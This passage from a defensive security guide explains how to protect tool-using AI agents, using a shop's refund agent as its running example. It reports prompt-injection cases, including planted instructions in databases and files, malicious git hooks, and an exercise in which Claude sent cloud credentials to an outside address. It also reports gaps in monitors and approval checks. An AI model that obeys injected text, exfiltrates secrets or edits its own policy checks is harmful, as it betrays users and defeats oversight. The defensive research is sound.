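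Tracking the origin of data also takes engineering work. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL requires a team to rewrite its agent, and FIDES requires it to adopt a new planner. A proxy that receives only tool calls and results can't replace them, because it has no record of how the model turned untrusted text into an argument. The rewrite is small for the refund agent, whose plan fits on a few lines, but it could be a large project for an existing general assistant.

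### Labels that are wrong or get lost

Every result above depends on the data having correct initial labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so FIDES had a complete list of the places where attacks could arrive. The shop has no such list and could easily miss a field like the delivery notes. Narisetty and colleagues add that the released version of FIDES treats a value with no label as trusted. A team should treat such values as untrusted instead.

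These systems also trust everything in the user's request, including text pasted from someone else. If a shop employee types "deal with this" and pastes in a customer's email, the planner makes its plan from a request that includes the customer's text. A separate box for pasted material would let the software label it as untrusted. Some people will still paste into the wrong box, so the limits on payments have to hold even when a label is wrong.

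Labels can also be lost when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but the applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent correctly treated the data as untrusted, then included the summary in its written instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated its instructions as a trusted request and also sent the data to an outside address.

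Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and data keeps its labels as it passes between agents. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with separate copies of CaMeL and 0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against the separate copies did so by crossing from data into instructions. The repair reduced task success on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 percentage points, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

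### What a branch can reveal

A program can disclose private data without sending any of it. Suppose the refund agent sends a supplier a routine notice only when Bob's order exceeds $500. The notice doesn't mention Bob, but its arrival reveals something about his order. Software can catch this by giving everything inside the conditional branch the condition's label.

CaMeL tracks how a condition affects variables in the branch that runs, but Garby and colleagues found that it overlooks the branch that doesn't. For example, a program might set a variable to "large" and change it to "small" only if Bob's order is small. If the order is large, the change never runs, so CaMeL doesn't raise the variable's label and treats it as public, although its value reveals the size of the order. CaMeL's retry loop has a similar flaw because it runs outside the tracked program. Each refusal can disclose one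 bit, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

FIDES deliberately leaves such leaks uncovered because Costa and colleagues judged that a complete guarantee would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private. Garby and colleagues show that a design can cover much more than Costa and colleagues expected. They created a small programming language for agents and gave a computer-checked proof that secrets can't affect the public results of any program written in it, apart from what an observer learns when a program fails to finish. Randori, which is written in this language, tests its plan with simulated tools until the plan works, so its retries never depend on real data.

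*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, a system that uses a compiler to check the agent's code before it runs. Private content stays in a sealed wrapper, and code that processes it can't print, write files or use the network. Garby and colleagues report that TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 AgentDojo attacks.

Preventing a one-bit leak about an order is seldom worth this effort for a lamp shop. A clinic whose agent sends a follow-up letter only to patients with a positive test result has a much stronger reason to prevent the leak, because anyone who knows whether a letter was sent also knows the test result.

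### When the text has to decide

Some requests make the agent's actions depend on untrusted text. One AgentDojo banking task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With policies off, CaMeL's planner responded by writing a loop with a branch for every tool, so that the file's contents would determine which actions to take. An attacker who controlled the file could therefore direct the agent, even though the program followed its plan exactly.

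Both of Randori's failures came from a task of this kind, in which the user asks the agent to pay whatever a text file says and the attacker has replaced the file. Software that relies only on labels must either refuse to let any file direct a payment, which also blocks honest bills, or accept the file and pay the attacker. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL failed on the same task, which its developers placed outside the threats they meant to address. A company can often avoid this choice by checking the file against a record that the attacker can't change. For example, if an invoice has to match a purchase order that an employee created earlier, a replaced invoice fails the comparison.

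An agent can also reach a wrong conclusion from correctly labelled data. For example, flattery in an email can still sway a refund decision. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gives an industrial example, in which an agent schedules maintenance using an estimate of how long a machine will last. If someone has tampered with the sensor readings, a call that reports three remaining cycles for a healthy machine can be "capability-legal and provenance-clean" and still be wrong.

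*ConfGuard* checks whether an estimate of a machine's remaining life is physically plausible. Remaining life can't rise, and it can't fall by more than one cycle per cycle of use, so the software compares each new estimate with earlier ones for the same machine. In tests on simulated aircraft engines, it sent 2.7% of undisturbed readings to a person. The check protects only the urgency of the maintenance decision, so injected text that changed other parts of the work order got through.

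The shop can check a damage claim against its own order history, though it has no physical law to check it against. If about 2% of lamps arrive damaged and one customer has reported damage on four of her last five orders, the software can hold her next refund for an employee to review, even if each claim sounds plausible.

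## Closing the paths around the policy check

The checks so far, whether they test an amount or trace an address to its source, apply only to requests that reach them. If the payment provider's key sits in a settings file on the machine where the refund agent runs, any program there that can read the file can move money without going through the refund service. The check is unavoidable only when every other way of causing the same effect is blocked.

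Most of the work is ordinary system administration. The shop has to move keys, separate accounts, close network routes and remove write permissions, and doing only some of this leaves a way round the policy check.

### Keeping keys away from the agent

Developers often give an agent its keys in environment variables or configuration files, because they configure other programs that way. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for agents in healthcare, reports an audit that found keys in start-up scripts, project folders and files that any user of the machine could read. Keys also leak while programs run. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) warns developers about printed output and the arguments passed to a program when it starts, since both can become visible outside the machine.

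A credential proxy is a small program that holds the key outside the agent's environment. The agent sends it a request with no key, or with a placeholder. The proxy checks the request, adds the real key, forwards the request and returns the answer. Someone who takes over the agent can use the proxy but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

An attacker who can use the proxy may not need the key. If the shop's proxy added the payment key to every request, the agent could refund $5,000 without seeing the key. The proxy therefore has to check each request before adding the key. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that does this for git, the program developers use to record and share changes to code. Before attaching the token that GitHub accepts, the proxy verifies a limited credential and confirms, for example, that the agent is sending changes only to the permitted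 branch.

Docker's sandboxes for coding agents also keep real keys on the user's machine, but by default they forward access to the user's SSH keys, which prove identity to other computers. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that a process in the sandbox can't read those keys but can have the host sign or authenticate with them. A team that doesn't need this access should switch it off.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a credential vault built by their own company, Corvic. Code in the sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub, although the researchers found no key in its environment variables, the file locations they tested or its own copy of the request. They also found no key in the replies from three outside services that repeat back whatever they receive. All 16 security probes gave the expected result,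 but the researchers did not test redirects, in which a server sends the caller to another address.

A separate connection in the same test failed because the vault put the key in a request header and the provider expected it in the web address. The failure disclosed nothing. Kenney and colleagues also scored threats by judgement, on a scale up to 25, before and after adding the vault. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because the vault hides a key without limiting what it can be used to do.

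The proxy also has to check responses, because a service may repeat the key in an error message. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a filter that masks certain keys in responses, including several encoded forms of them, but the filter can miss a key that a service splits across two fields.

Short-lived, narrow tokens limit the damage when a credential leaks. The shop could issue one that expires after ten minutes and works only for requesting refunds. A stolen copy would soon stop working, but an agent following a malicious email needs only a second to misuse a valid token, so the narrow scope matters more than the expiry time. Kim et al. find that agent software still handles secrets without standard practices.

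### The confused deputy and its two sources of authority

Even when a credential is kept secret, the program that holds it can be made to use it for the wrong person. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the incident that gave this problem its name. Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so the company had given it permission to write in its own directory, which also held the billing records. When a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

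The code that wrote the output had been correct until someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and no way to specify which one it was using. He prefers capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise its use. A user who couldn't write to the billing file would have no capability to pass to the compiler for that file.

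The refund agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has the shop's permission to issue refunds, and it takes the order to refund from a customer's email. The AISVS draft's separate tests of the agent's and the customer's permissions address this, and the refund service can run them with two credentials. The agent's own token proves which program is calling, and a record signed by the shop's login system proves that Alice is signed in and may request refunds on her orders. The agent can pass on Alice's record but can't forge one for Bob, so the refund service rejects a request to refund Bob's rug even if the model accepts it.

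A common mistake is to log only the agent's identity. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), published in May by six national security agencies, gives the example of a company that grants a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, contracts and email. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. Also recording the user who made the original request would help an investigator, and giving each agent its own credential would let the company revoke one agent's access without stopping the others.

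This doesn't protect Alice from instructions that arrive in her own session. A line planted in her email could still trigger a refund request on one of her orders, and the request would pass both permission tests. Standards for agents' identities are also unsettled. NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, is still collecting comments on a concept paper for its project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

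### What a sandbox shares with the host

Isolation limits which files, programs and devices an agent's code can reach. The main methods differ in how much of the host computer they share with that code. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs open files and use the network by sending it requests called system calls.

| Method | How it confines a program | What it shares with the host | Usual mistake |
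| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System-call filter | The kernel refuses certain kinds of request | The kernel and, without other controls, all files the program's account can open | Using it to protect particular files, although it generally can't tell one file name from another |
| Container | The kernel gives the program its own view of files, processes and the network | The kernel, and any folders the operator adds | Letting the agent control the host's container software, which gives it access to the whole environment |
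| Micro-virtual machine (microVM) | The program gets a separate kernel on simulated hardware | The hypervisor, which runs the virtual machine; the physical hardware; any folders the operator adds | Sharing a folder whose files later run on the host |

A flaw in a shared kernel can let a program escape a filter or a container. To escape a microVM, the program would normally have to defeat the hypervisor, which gives it much less to attack. Teams often combine these methods. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* uses a process sandbox that relies on the same kernel features as containers. Inside the sandbox, files that aren't on an approved list appear not to exist, so an agent that looks for cloud credentials gets "No such file or directory" rather than a refusal.

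The refund agent doesn't run code written by the model, so a container with few permissions and a system-call filter is a reasonable choice. A coding agent routinely runs scripts it has written, which justifies a microVM. The AISVS draft chapter on agents, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, requires at Level 1 that each tool run in a sandbox with only the file, network and system-call permissions it needs.

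Shared folders are the easiest part of a microVM to get wrong. If a developer shares a project folder with write access, the agent can change files that later run on the developer's machine, such as build scripts, editor tasks and git hooks, which git runs automatically. Changes to hooks don't show up in git diff. Docker offers a mode in which the agent works on a private copy and the original is read-only, but the agent can still read any password left in the folder.

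Tool servers leave another gap because they can run outside the sandbox. In Docker's sandboxes, local servers that supply tools through the Model Context Protocol run on the host, outside the microVM. Anthropic moved such servers out of the virtual machine in its Cowork product because they were hard to audit inside it and some had to work with programs on the host, according to *How we contain Claude across products*. A team that installs such a server has to restrict it separately.

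### Outbound traffic and approved services

An agent in a sandbox with an open internet connection can still send out anything it reads. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repeats. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences check for departures from what the user wants, and here the user had entered the request. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have prevented this.

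The network should therefore refuse outbound traffic unless a rule allows it. The University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* advises the university's developers to deny traffic by default and widen access deliberately. A proxy outside the sandbox has to enforce the rules, because code inside could ignore a proxy setting. The rules also have to cover every kind of traffic. Docker's sandboxes route web and other TCP connections through a proxy on the host, disable UDP by default, and apply the policy to DNS lookups, which turn names into network addresses. Leaving DNS open is a common oversight, and it lets code send private text to an outsider's server inside the name being looked up.

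Data sent to an approved destination can still reach an attacker. Anthropic's Cowork had to allow connections to Anthropic's own API to work. A security researcher showed that a malicious file in a user's folder could supply an attacker's API key and get Claude to upload the user's other files to the attacker's account. The network proxy let the upload through because it went to an approved address.

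Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token, so a request with an outsider's key fails. The company now assumes that allowing an address grants access to every function available there. The shop should examine each of its allowed services in the same way. For instance, if the payment provider lets callers add a personal message to a refund receipt, the refund service should leave that field empty. Otherwise, a refund could send private data by email.

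### Repeating the check where the effect happens

The service that carries out the action should repeat the authorisation check against its own current records, even if a proxy has already approved the call.

Services often skip the policy check because they trust anything that arrives from the internal network, or because they reuse an old decision. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a support agent that checks permissions once at start-up and relies on the saved results. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component can use account functions that should have required a fresh check, and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. At Level 2, the AISVS draft requires a new decision on every call.

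The receiving service must also check that a token was meant for it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires tool servers to accept only tokens issued for their own use, and forbids them to pass a user's token through to another service. Otherwise a token that Alice gave to a calendar tool might also work at the shop's order database, and a thief could steal it from whichever service is less secure and use it at the other.

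### Rules, logs and settings

These protections fail if the agent can rewrite the rules. Palumbo and colleagues state that FORGE's guarantee does not cover policies that would let an agent change its own policy or the monitoring process. The agent must also be unable to change the program that evaluates the rules, the list of permitted addresses, the proxy's settings and the instructions for deploying new versions. If it could switch the policy check from "block" to "warn", for example, it could take forbidden actions without changing the policy itself.

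Such settings can be hard to recognise. Claude Code used to read a project's settings file before asking the user whether to trust the project. The file could specify commands to run at start-up, so a stranger's project could run them before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the file.

The agent should run under an account that can't write to any of these files. A coding agent needs more care, because its job is to change files. If the refund rules are in the same code repository as the website, an agent assigned to fix a web page could edit them, and an automatic release would put the edit into effect. The shop can keep the rules in a separate repository, or require a named employee to approve any change to the folder that contains them.

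Logs need protection from deletion too. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance gives the example of an agent that installs security updates and has write access to the whole file system. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agent should have had access only to the software it updates. The shop's agent can send log entries to a separate service, run by a different administrator, that allows additions but not changes.

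### Kairos and the isolation boundary

A policy check on tool calls covers only the tools that developers connected to it. FORGE's guarantee holds only if developers place a check at every point where a relevant action can leave the system. A shell command that developers overlooked or a script that the agent writes may bypass every check.

*Kairos*, published in October 2026, moves the policy check to the edge of the sandbox. The agent runs unmodified in a microVM with only three channels to the outside: its working files, the network, and the terminal through which the user gives it a task. The monitor receives the same kind of event whether the agent writes a file through a tool call or a script. The check therefore doesn't depend on how the agent produced an effect, and a new tool can't bypass it.

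Its policy lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive that data. For each effect, the monitor makes one of three decisions:

- **Refuse** it if a written rule forbids it.
- **Release** it if the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a command, come from trusted sources and the destination may receive the data.
- **Defer** it in every other case.

Suppose a coding agent is following a set-up guide from an untrusted website, and one step is to install a git hook. Many harmless guides include this step, so refusing it would often block legitimate work, but a malicious hook could steal a key later. *Kairos* writes the hook to a temporary copy of the files that only the agent sees. The agent keeps working, and its next commit runs the hook. If the hook tries to send out a private key, the policy blocks the request, and the attempt gives the monitor evidence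 for discarding the hook before it reaches the real files.

The monitor in *Kairos* can hold network requests as well. When a request would change something outside, the agent receives a stand-in answer and continues while the real request waits. A request to fetch a web page can't wait, because the agent needs the page's contents, so the monitor has to decide whether to allow it before sending it.

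A second language model, called the oracle, decides by default whether to release deferred effects, though a person could do this instead. Its input includes the user's task, the origin of each value and the agent's actions so far. It can release only what the policy deferred and cannot overrule a refusal. If it fails or gives an unreadable answer, the monitor refuses the effect. Some of the oracle's input is untrusted text, so an attacker may manipulate it into releasing something harmful, but every effect must still pass the monitor.

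The researchers compared *Kairos* with other defences on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL, with policies on | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| *Kairos*, refusing everything it would defer | No measurable difference from full *Kairos* | 42.7% |
| *Kairos* | 2.7% | 85.1% |

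Most of the security therefore came from the written policy, while deferral and the oracle doubled the number of tasks the agent could finish. When an attacker rewrote its text over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks on a smaller agent model succeeded with *Kairos*, compared with 52.4% without a defence. That attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked, so one who studied the oracle would probably do better. Most of the attacks that still succeeded exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document.

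Deferral harms long tasks more because later steps may depend on an effect that hasn't happened. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks under attack, *Kairos* reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 55.5% to 37.1%, while reducing attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%. The monitor adds about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.15 milliseconds to each network request. The oracle's calls increase token use by 17.7% in normal use and 33.6% under attack.

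These benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so they have no sandbox boundary to guard. The researchers converted each simulated tool call into an event for the monitor, and the policy included each tool's name and which argument held the destination. The success rates therefore measure how well *Kairos* decides with that information, and are weak evidence of how well it decides from raw files and network traffic. That is harder because a refund appears at the boundary as a web request, and the monitor has to work out from its contents whether a rule about "refunds on Alice's orders" applies. A check on declared tools has more information about each action but misses actions taken outside those tools, so it makes sense to combine it with a check at the boundary where an agent can run its own code.

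*Kairos* also tracks origins by comparing values, so it can miss a private file that an agent encodes before sending. In that case, the design guarantees only that the request passes through the monitor. The prototype leaves the agent's own credentials inside the microVM, so it still needs a credential proxy. The refund agent has four narrow tools and no shell, so *Kairos* would add little to what its refund service already provides.

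### The refund agent before and after

Suppose the first version of the shop's agent runs on one server, with all its keys in a single settings file. The developers then apply the six measures.

| Component | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's process | Holds the payment key and the passwords for orders and mail | Holds its own ten-minute token and the customer's signed session record |
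| Refund tool | Calls the payment provider directly | Calls the refund service, which holds the only payment key |
| Nightly refund script | Has its own payment key | Has no key and sends its requests to the refund service |
| Order database | Lets the agent read and change every order | Accepts only a lookup service, which returns the signed-in customer's orders |
| Mail gateway | Accepts any recipient | Takes the recipient from the customer's session record |
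| Connection to the model | Uses a key from the settings file | Goes through a proxy that adds the key for the shop's own account |
| Network | Reaches any address | Reaches the refund, lookup, mail and log services and the model proxy |
| Refund rules and release settings | Sit in a folder the agent can edit | Sit in a repository that the agent's account can't write to |
| Log | Is a file on the same server | Is a separate service that accepts only new entries |

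In the first version, an attacker who gained full control of the agent's process, rather than just persuading the model, could copy the payment key, use it from another computer and delete the log. In the second, the same attacker could request refunds only for customers with open sessions, under the shop's rules and to the cards used to pay. The attacker could still read those customers' orders and send them misleading messages.

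If one process served many customers in turn, it could also carry Alice's details into Bob's session. The shop therefore starts a fresh container for each conversation and deletes it afterwards. This adds a little start-up time, which matters less for email than it would for live chat.

### What remains trusted

The shop still relies on the host, the container software, the login system, the refund service and the proxies. Whoever controls the host can usually read the memory of everything on it, so the refund service should run on a different machine from the agent. The proxies also hold several keys in one place, which makes them an attractive target. Kenney and colleagues recall that Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to the stored secrets of its hosted applications in 2024 and advised affected users to replace them. The shop should practise replacing its own keys before an emergency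 requires it.

Software that a team writes itself deserves the most suspicion. Across Anthropic's products, the widely used isolation tools held, while the company's own network proxy failed. The shop can't avoid writing some code, but it can keep that code short and use established software for the rest.

The shop still has to trust its administrators, because somebody has to be able to change the rules. Two people can share responsibility for changes to the refund policy, and the finance manager's separate login prevents the engineers from changing the provider's daily cap. But no arrangement of accounts protects the shop if everyone with access agrees to misuse it.

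Isolation also makes an agent harder to watch. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software couldn't see inside its virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Old systems and other compromises

The strictest design is sometimes less reliable. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine, so any failure at start-up left the user without a working agent. Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside the virtual machine. The code that the agent executes still runs inside, where the file and network limits apply. The company judged the loss of security to be small, and users could now ask the agent what had gone wrong.

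Older systems can force larger concessions. Apollo's *Limitations* acknowledges that its tool server passes users' tokens through to company data services, which the Model Context Protocol forbids. Many of those services identify a user only from the original token, so a compliant server would break their existing access controls. A company in this position could put a small service in front of the old system to exchange the user's token for one that works only there. If it can't, it should at least keep the tokens short-lived and list every service that accepts them.

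The shop may have a similar problem if its order database supports only one shared password. The shop can give that password only to the lookup service, have that service filter orders by customer, and block every other network route to the database. The filter is then the only thing separating one customer's data from another's, so it needs the same review as the refund rules.

A payment provider may likewise offer a single key that can issue refunds, pay new recipients and change account settings. Keeping the key inside the refund service stops the agent from using its other functions, but a flaw in the service would expose them all. The shop could limit the loss by moving most of its money out of that account each day, or it could change provider. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance goes further and recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. If the shop can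 neither restrict what the key can do nor cap the loss, it should leave refunds to its employees.

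## Approvals, limits and recovery for high-impact actions

The shop's employees still issue every refund above $200, because the agent's rules block refunds that large. The agent could save them time by preparing these refunds for their approval. But an employee might approve a harmful refund, or approve one refund while the software pays another. Careful design can largely prevent such a swap, but it can do much less to stop an employee from approving refunds without checking them.

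### An approval for one exact action

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, argue that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval itself and the approval is tied to the exact action that follows. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat fails the first condition, because anyone who can write there can answer. Approving a whole session fails the second, because the agent can use the approval for a different call.

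Many agent frameworks don't ensure that an approved action stays unchanged and runs only once. Kodathala and colleagues could measure the link between approval and action in eight approval mechanisms. In four of them, something could still change the action after a person approved it. In five, restoring an earlier saved state let an action run twice on one approval.

At Level 2, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security* requires the approver to see the complete parameters in canonical form. It also requires software to cryptographically bind each approval to those parameters, accept it only once and reject it after a set time.

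Suppose Alice's $340 armchair arrives with a split frame. The shop has added a third outcome, "ask", to its refund rules. It applies to refunds above $200 and up to $500, the provider's limit for a single refund.

1. The refund service puts the agent's call into canonical form and takes the customer and card from its own records. Every condition passes except the $200 limit, so the result is "ask".
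2. The service stores the request with a nonce (a random number used only once) and an expiry time 15 minutes away. The agent receives only a reference number.
3. An employee signs in to an approval page that the agent can't reach. The page shows $340.00, the card ending 4417, the armchair, the price paid and any earlier refunds. It also warns that the shop can't recall the money.
4. The employee looks at Alice's photographs and approves. A passkey, a cryptographic key held on the employee's phone, signs the approval.
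5. The service verifies the signature and the time, then runs the other rules again in case someone has refunded the order in the meantime.
6. It marks the approval as used and pays the stored request, ignoring anything the agent has sent since.

The signature covers a hash. If Δ is the canonical request, *id* the reference number and *n* the nonce, the passkey signs, in simplified form:

*c* = H(H(Δ), *id*, *n*)

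Changing the amount by one cent changes H(Δ), so the signature no longer matches. Resending an approval fails because the service has already marked it as used. If nobody answers within 15 minutes, the request lapses and the shop pays nothing.

The passkey signs *c* without displaying what it stands for, so the employee depends on the page to show the right refund. Trusted software therefore has to build the page from the stored request. In one test, an agent was asked to email a report to the user's boss. It added a second recipient and left that out of its description. All fifteen language models acting as approvers accepted the request when shown the description and refused it when shown the actual call. Across 23 attack examples, the models refused 30% when shown the agent's descriptions and 98% when shown the full details. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the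 test messages contained placeholder text.

No people took part in those tests. With a simulated approver that believed whatever the agent wrote, 54% of attacks succeeded, even when the correct details were on the same page. Removing the agent's explanation reduced this to 5%, so the shop's approval page should leave that explanation out.

### How well people review

An exact description of the next action may still not show what is wrong with it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send that auditor a file. The recipient is correct, but the agent filled the file with raw invoice data several steps earlier.

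They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about harmful requests. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
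| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, but reviewers with the best display still approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. The benefit of rearranging the facts is uncertain, because the adjusted improvement of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. Half the requests these reviewers saw were harmful, and an employee who sees one harmful request a month will probably be less alert than they were.

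Approval fatigue makes this worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most prompts are for safe commands.

In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

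The testers and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. The classifier missed 116. Reviewers with a 13.6% catch rate whose misses were independent of the classifier's would have stopped about 16 of those, but the testers stopped only six. Adding a tired human reviewer behind the classifier would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gap is large enough to take seriously, even though Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result and the testers weren't working on their own code, where they might have been more careful.

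Reviewers also rely too much on automated output, which is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they thought well of AI. An approval page that requires a written reason to refuse but only a click to approve would encourage reviewers to approve actions they should refuse.

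Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how good their review was. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise a coding agent. Participants often felt sure of their work while missing defects that caused no visible failure. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

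### Fewer approvals, chosen better

If a shop received a hundred customer emails a day and an employee had to approve every reply and refund, the employee would face more than a hundred prompts a day. By the afternoon, they would be well past the point where Anthropic's testers caught 5%. Asking only about refunds above $200 might leave three or four prompts a day, giving the employee time to look at the photographs or phone the customer.

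Too many prompts also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain the command's effect.

Employees don't review actions below an approval threshold, which is a reason to ask for approval more often. Ten false claims of $190 each would never reach an employee. Rules that consider a user's actions together can catch some of these cases. By default, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built asks for a new approval once a user's actions within ten minutes reach five, or $200 in total.

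An employee can also review a random sample of small refunds after payment. If 10% of refunds are false, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). The employee still has to recognise it, but can take as long as necessary. For most shops this is a better use of time than approving every refund in advance.

Users can also approve a whole plan at once, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes as a replacement for step-by-step prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, so they evidently read them, though many rejections may concern coding preferences rather than safety. Approving a plan doesn't help if the plan doesn't specify the important details.

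If software can establish that an action breaks a rule, it should block the action without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to supply evidence to reviewers, but it could also block actions directly. Using it to block actions reduced the share of one agent's runs with harmful effects from 43.3% to 5.0%.

A refusal should also be hard to reverse by asking again. When Kodathala and colleagues simulated an inattentive approver, an agent that could send unlimited requests always got approval eventually. With limits on pending requests and a lockout after three refusals, it still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. The shop can bar the agent from requesting a refund on the same order after an employee has refused one.

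If nobody is available to answer an approval request, the system should deny it. Anthropic's Claude Code does this for unattended runs in manual mode, denying any call that needs approval unless a rule already allows it.

### Caps, budgets and the worst day

Unlike approvals, a limit on total refunds protects against refunds that the rules wrongly allow, because it applies even if nobody has noticed a problem.

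| Limit | Example setting | What happens when the agent reaches it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step budget | 12 tool calls for each customer email | The software ends the task and passes the email to an employee |
| Rate limit | Five refunds in any ten minutes | Further refunds wait |
| Spending cap | $2,000 a day at the payment provider | The provider rejects further refunds |
| Circuit breaker | Twice the usual hourly total of refunds | The refund service stops all refunds until an employee resets it |

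Budgets must cover everything that one request triggers. If an agent can start ten helpers and each gets its own 12 steps, the real budget is 120 steps. The AISVS draft therefore requires counters that track the whole chain of requests and stop it at the limit.

Suppose a bug makes the policy check approve 1,000 refunds of $200 in one day that it should have refused. Without a cap, the loss is $200,000. If the provider enforces a $2,000 daily cap, only ten refunds go through and the loss is $2,000.

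With only the rate limit, the agent could still pay 720 refunds a day, or $144,000, because a day has 144 ten-minute periods. The rate limit slows the loss enough for someone to react, but only the cap keeps the total loss small.

The $2,000 figure holds only if the cap covers every credential that can draw on the account. A cap that resets at midnight also permits $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after, which a rolling 24-hour cap prevents.

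The cap can hurt honest customers, because after ten false refunds nobody else can get a refund that day. A smaller limit for each customer makes it harder for one person to use up the whole cap. The shop should set the overall cap a little above what it refunds on its busiest ordinary day, since a cap it has to raise every week will soon be too high to protect the shop.

A circuit breaker has the same weakness, because someone could trip it deliberately. Each customer's session should have its own breaker that trips first, and the general breaker should respond to problems across many sessions.

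### Actions the shop can take back

Some harm can be prevented if the software prepares an action and waits before completing it. It can save a reply as a draft for a person to send, or hold a finished reply in the shop's outbox for, say, ten minutes, during which software can still cancel it. *Kairos* applies a similar idea at the edge of a sandbox.

Refunds can wait longer, because customers are used to waiting a few days for their money. If the service collects the day's refunds and sends them at 6 p.m., the 1,000 false refunds appear as a $200,000 batch before any money has moved. The delay helps only if something checks the batch. A batch totalling five times the usual amount should be held automatically, and the circuit breaker should freeze any refunds still waiting.

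Soft deletion marks a record as deleted and hides it, but keeps the contents for a fixed period. The agent's credential must not allow it to erase the record permanently, or the agent could turn a recoverable mistake into a lasting one. Customers' requests to erase their data still need a separate process that permanently deletes it.

Once an action has taken effect, the only option left may be a compensating transaction, a further action that offsets it. For example, cancelling a voucher offsets issuing it, provided the customer hasn't spent it. The AISVS draft asks teams to define and test compensating actions where rollback is feasible, and to check after each action whether the result matches the intention.

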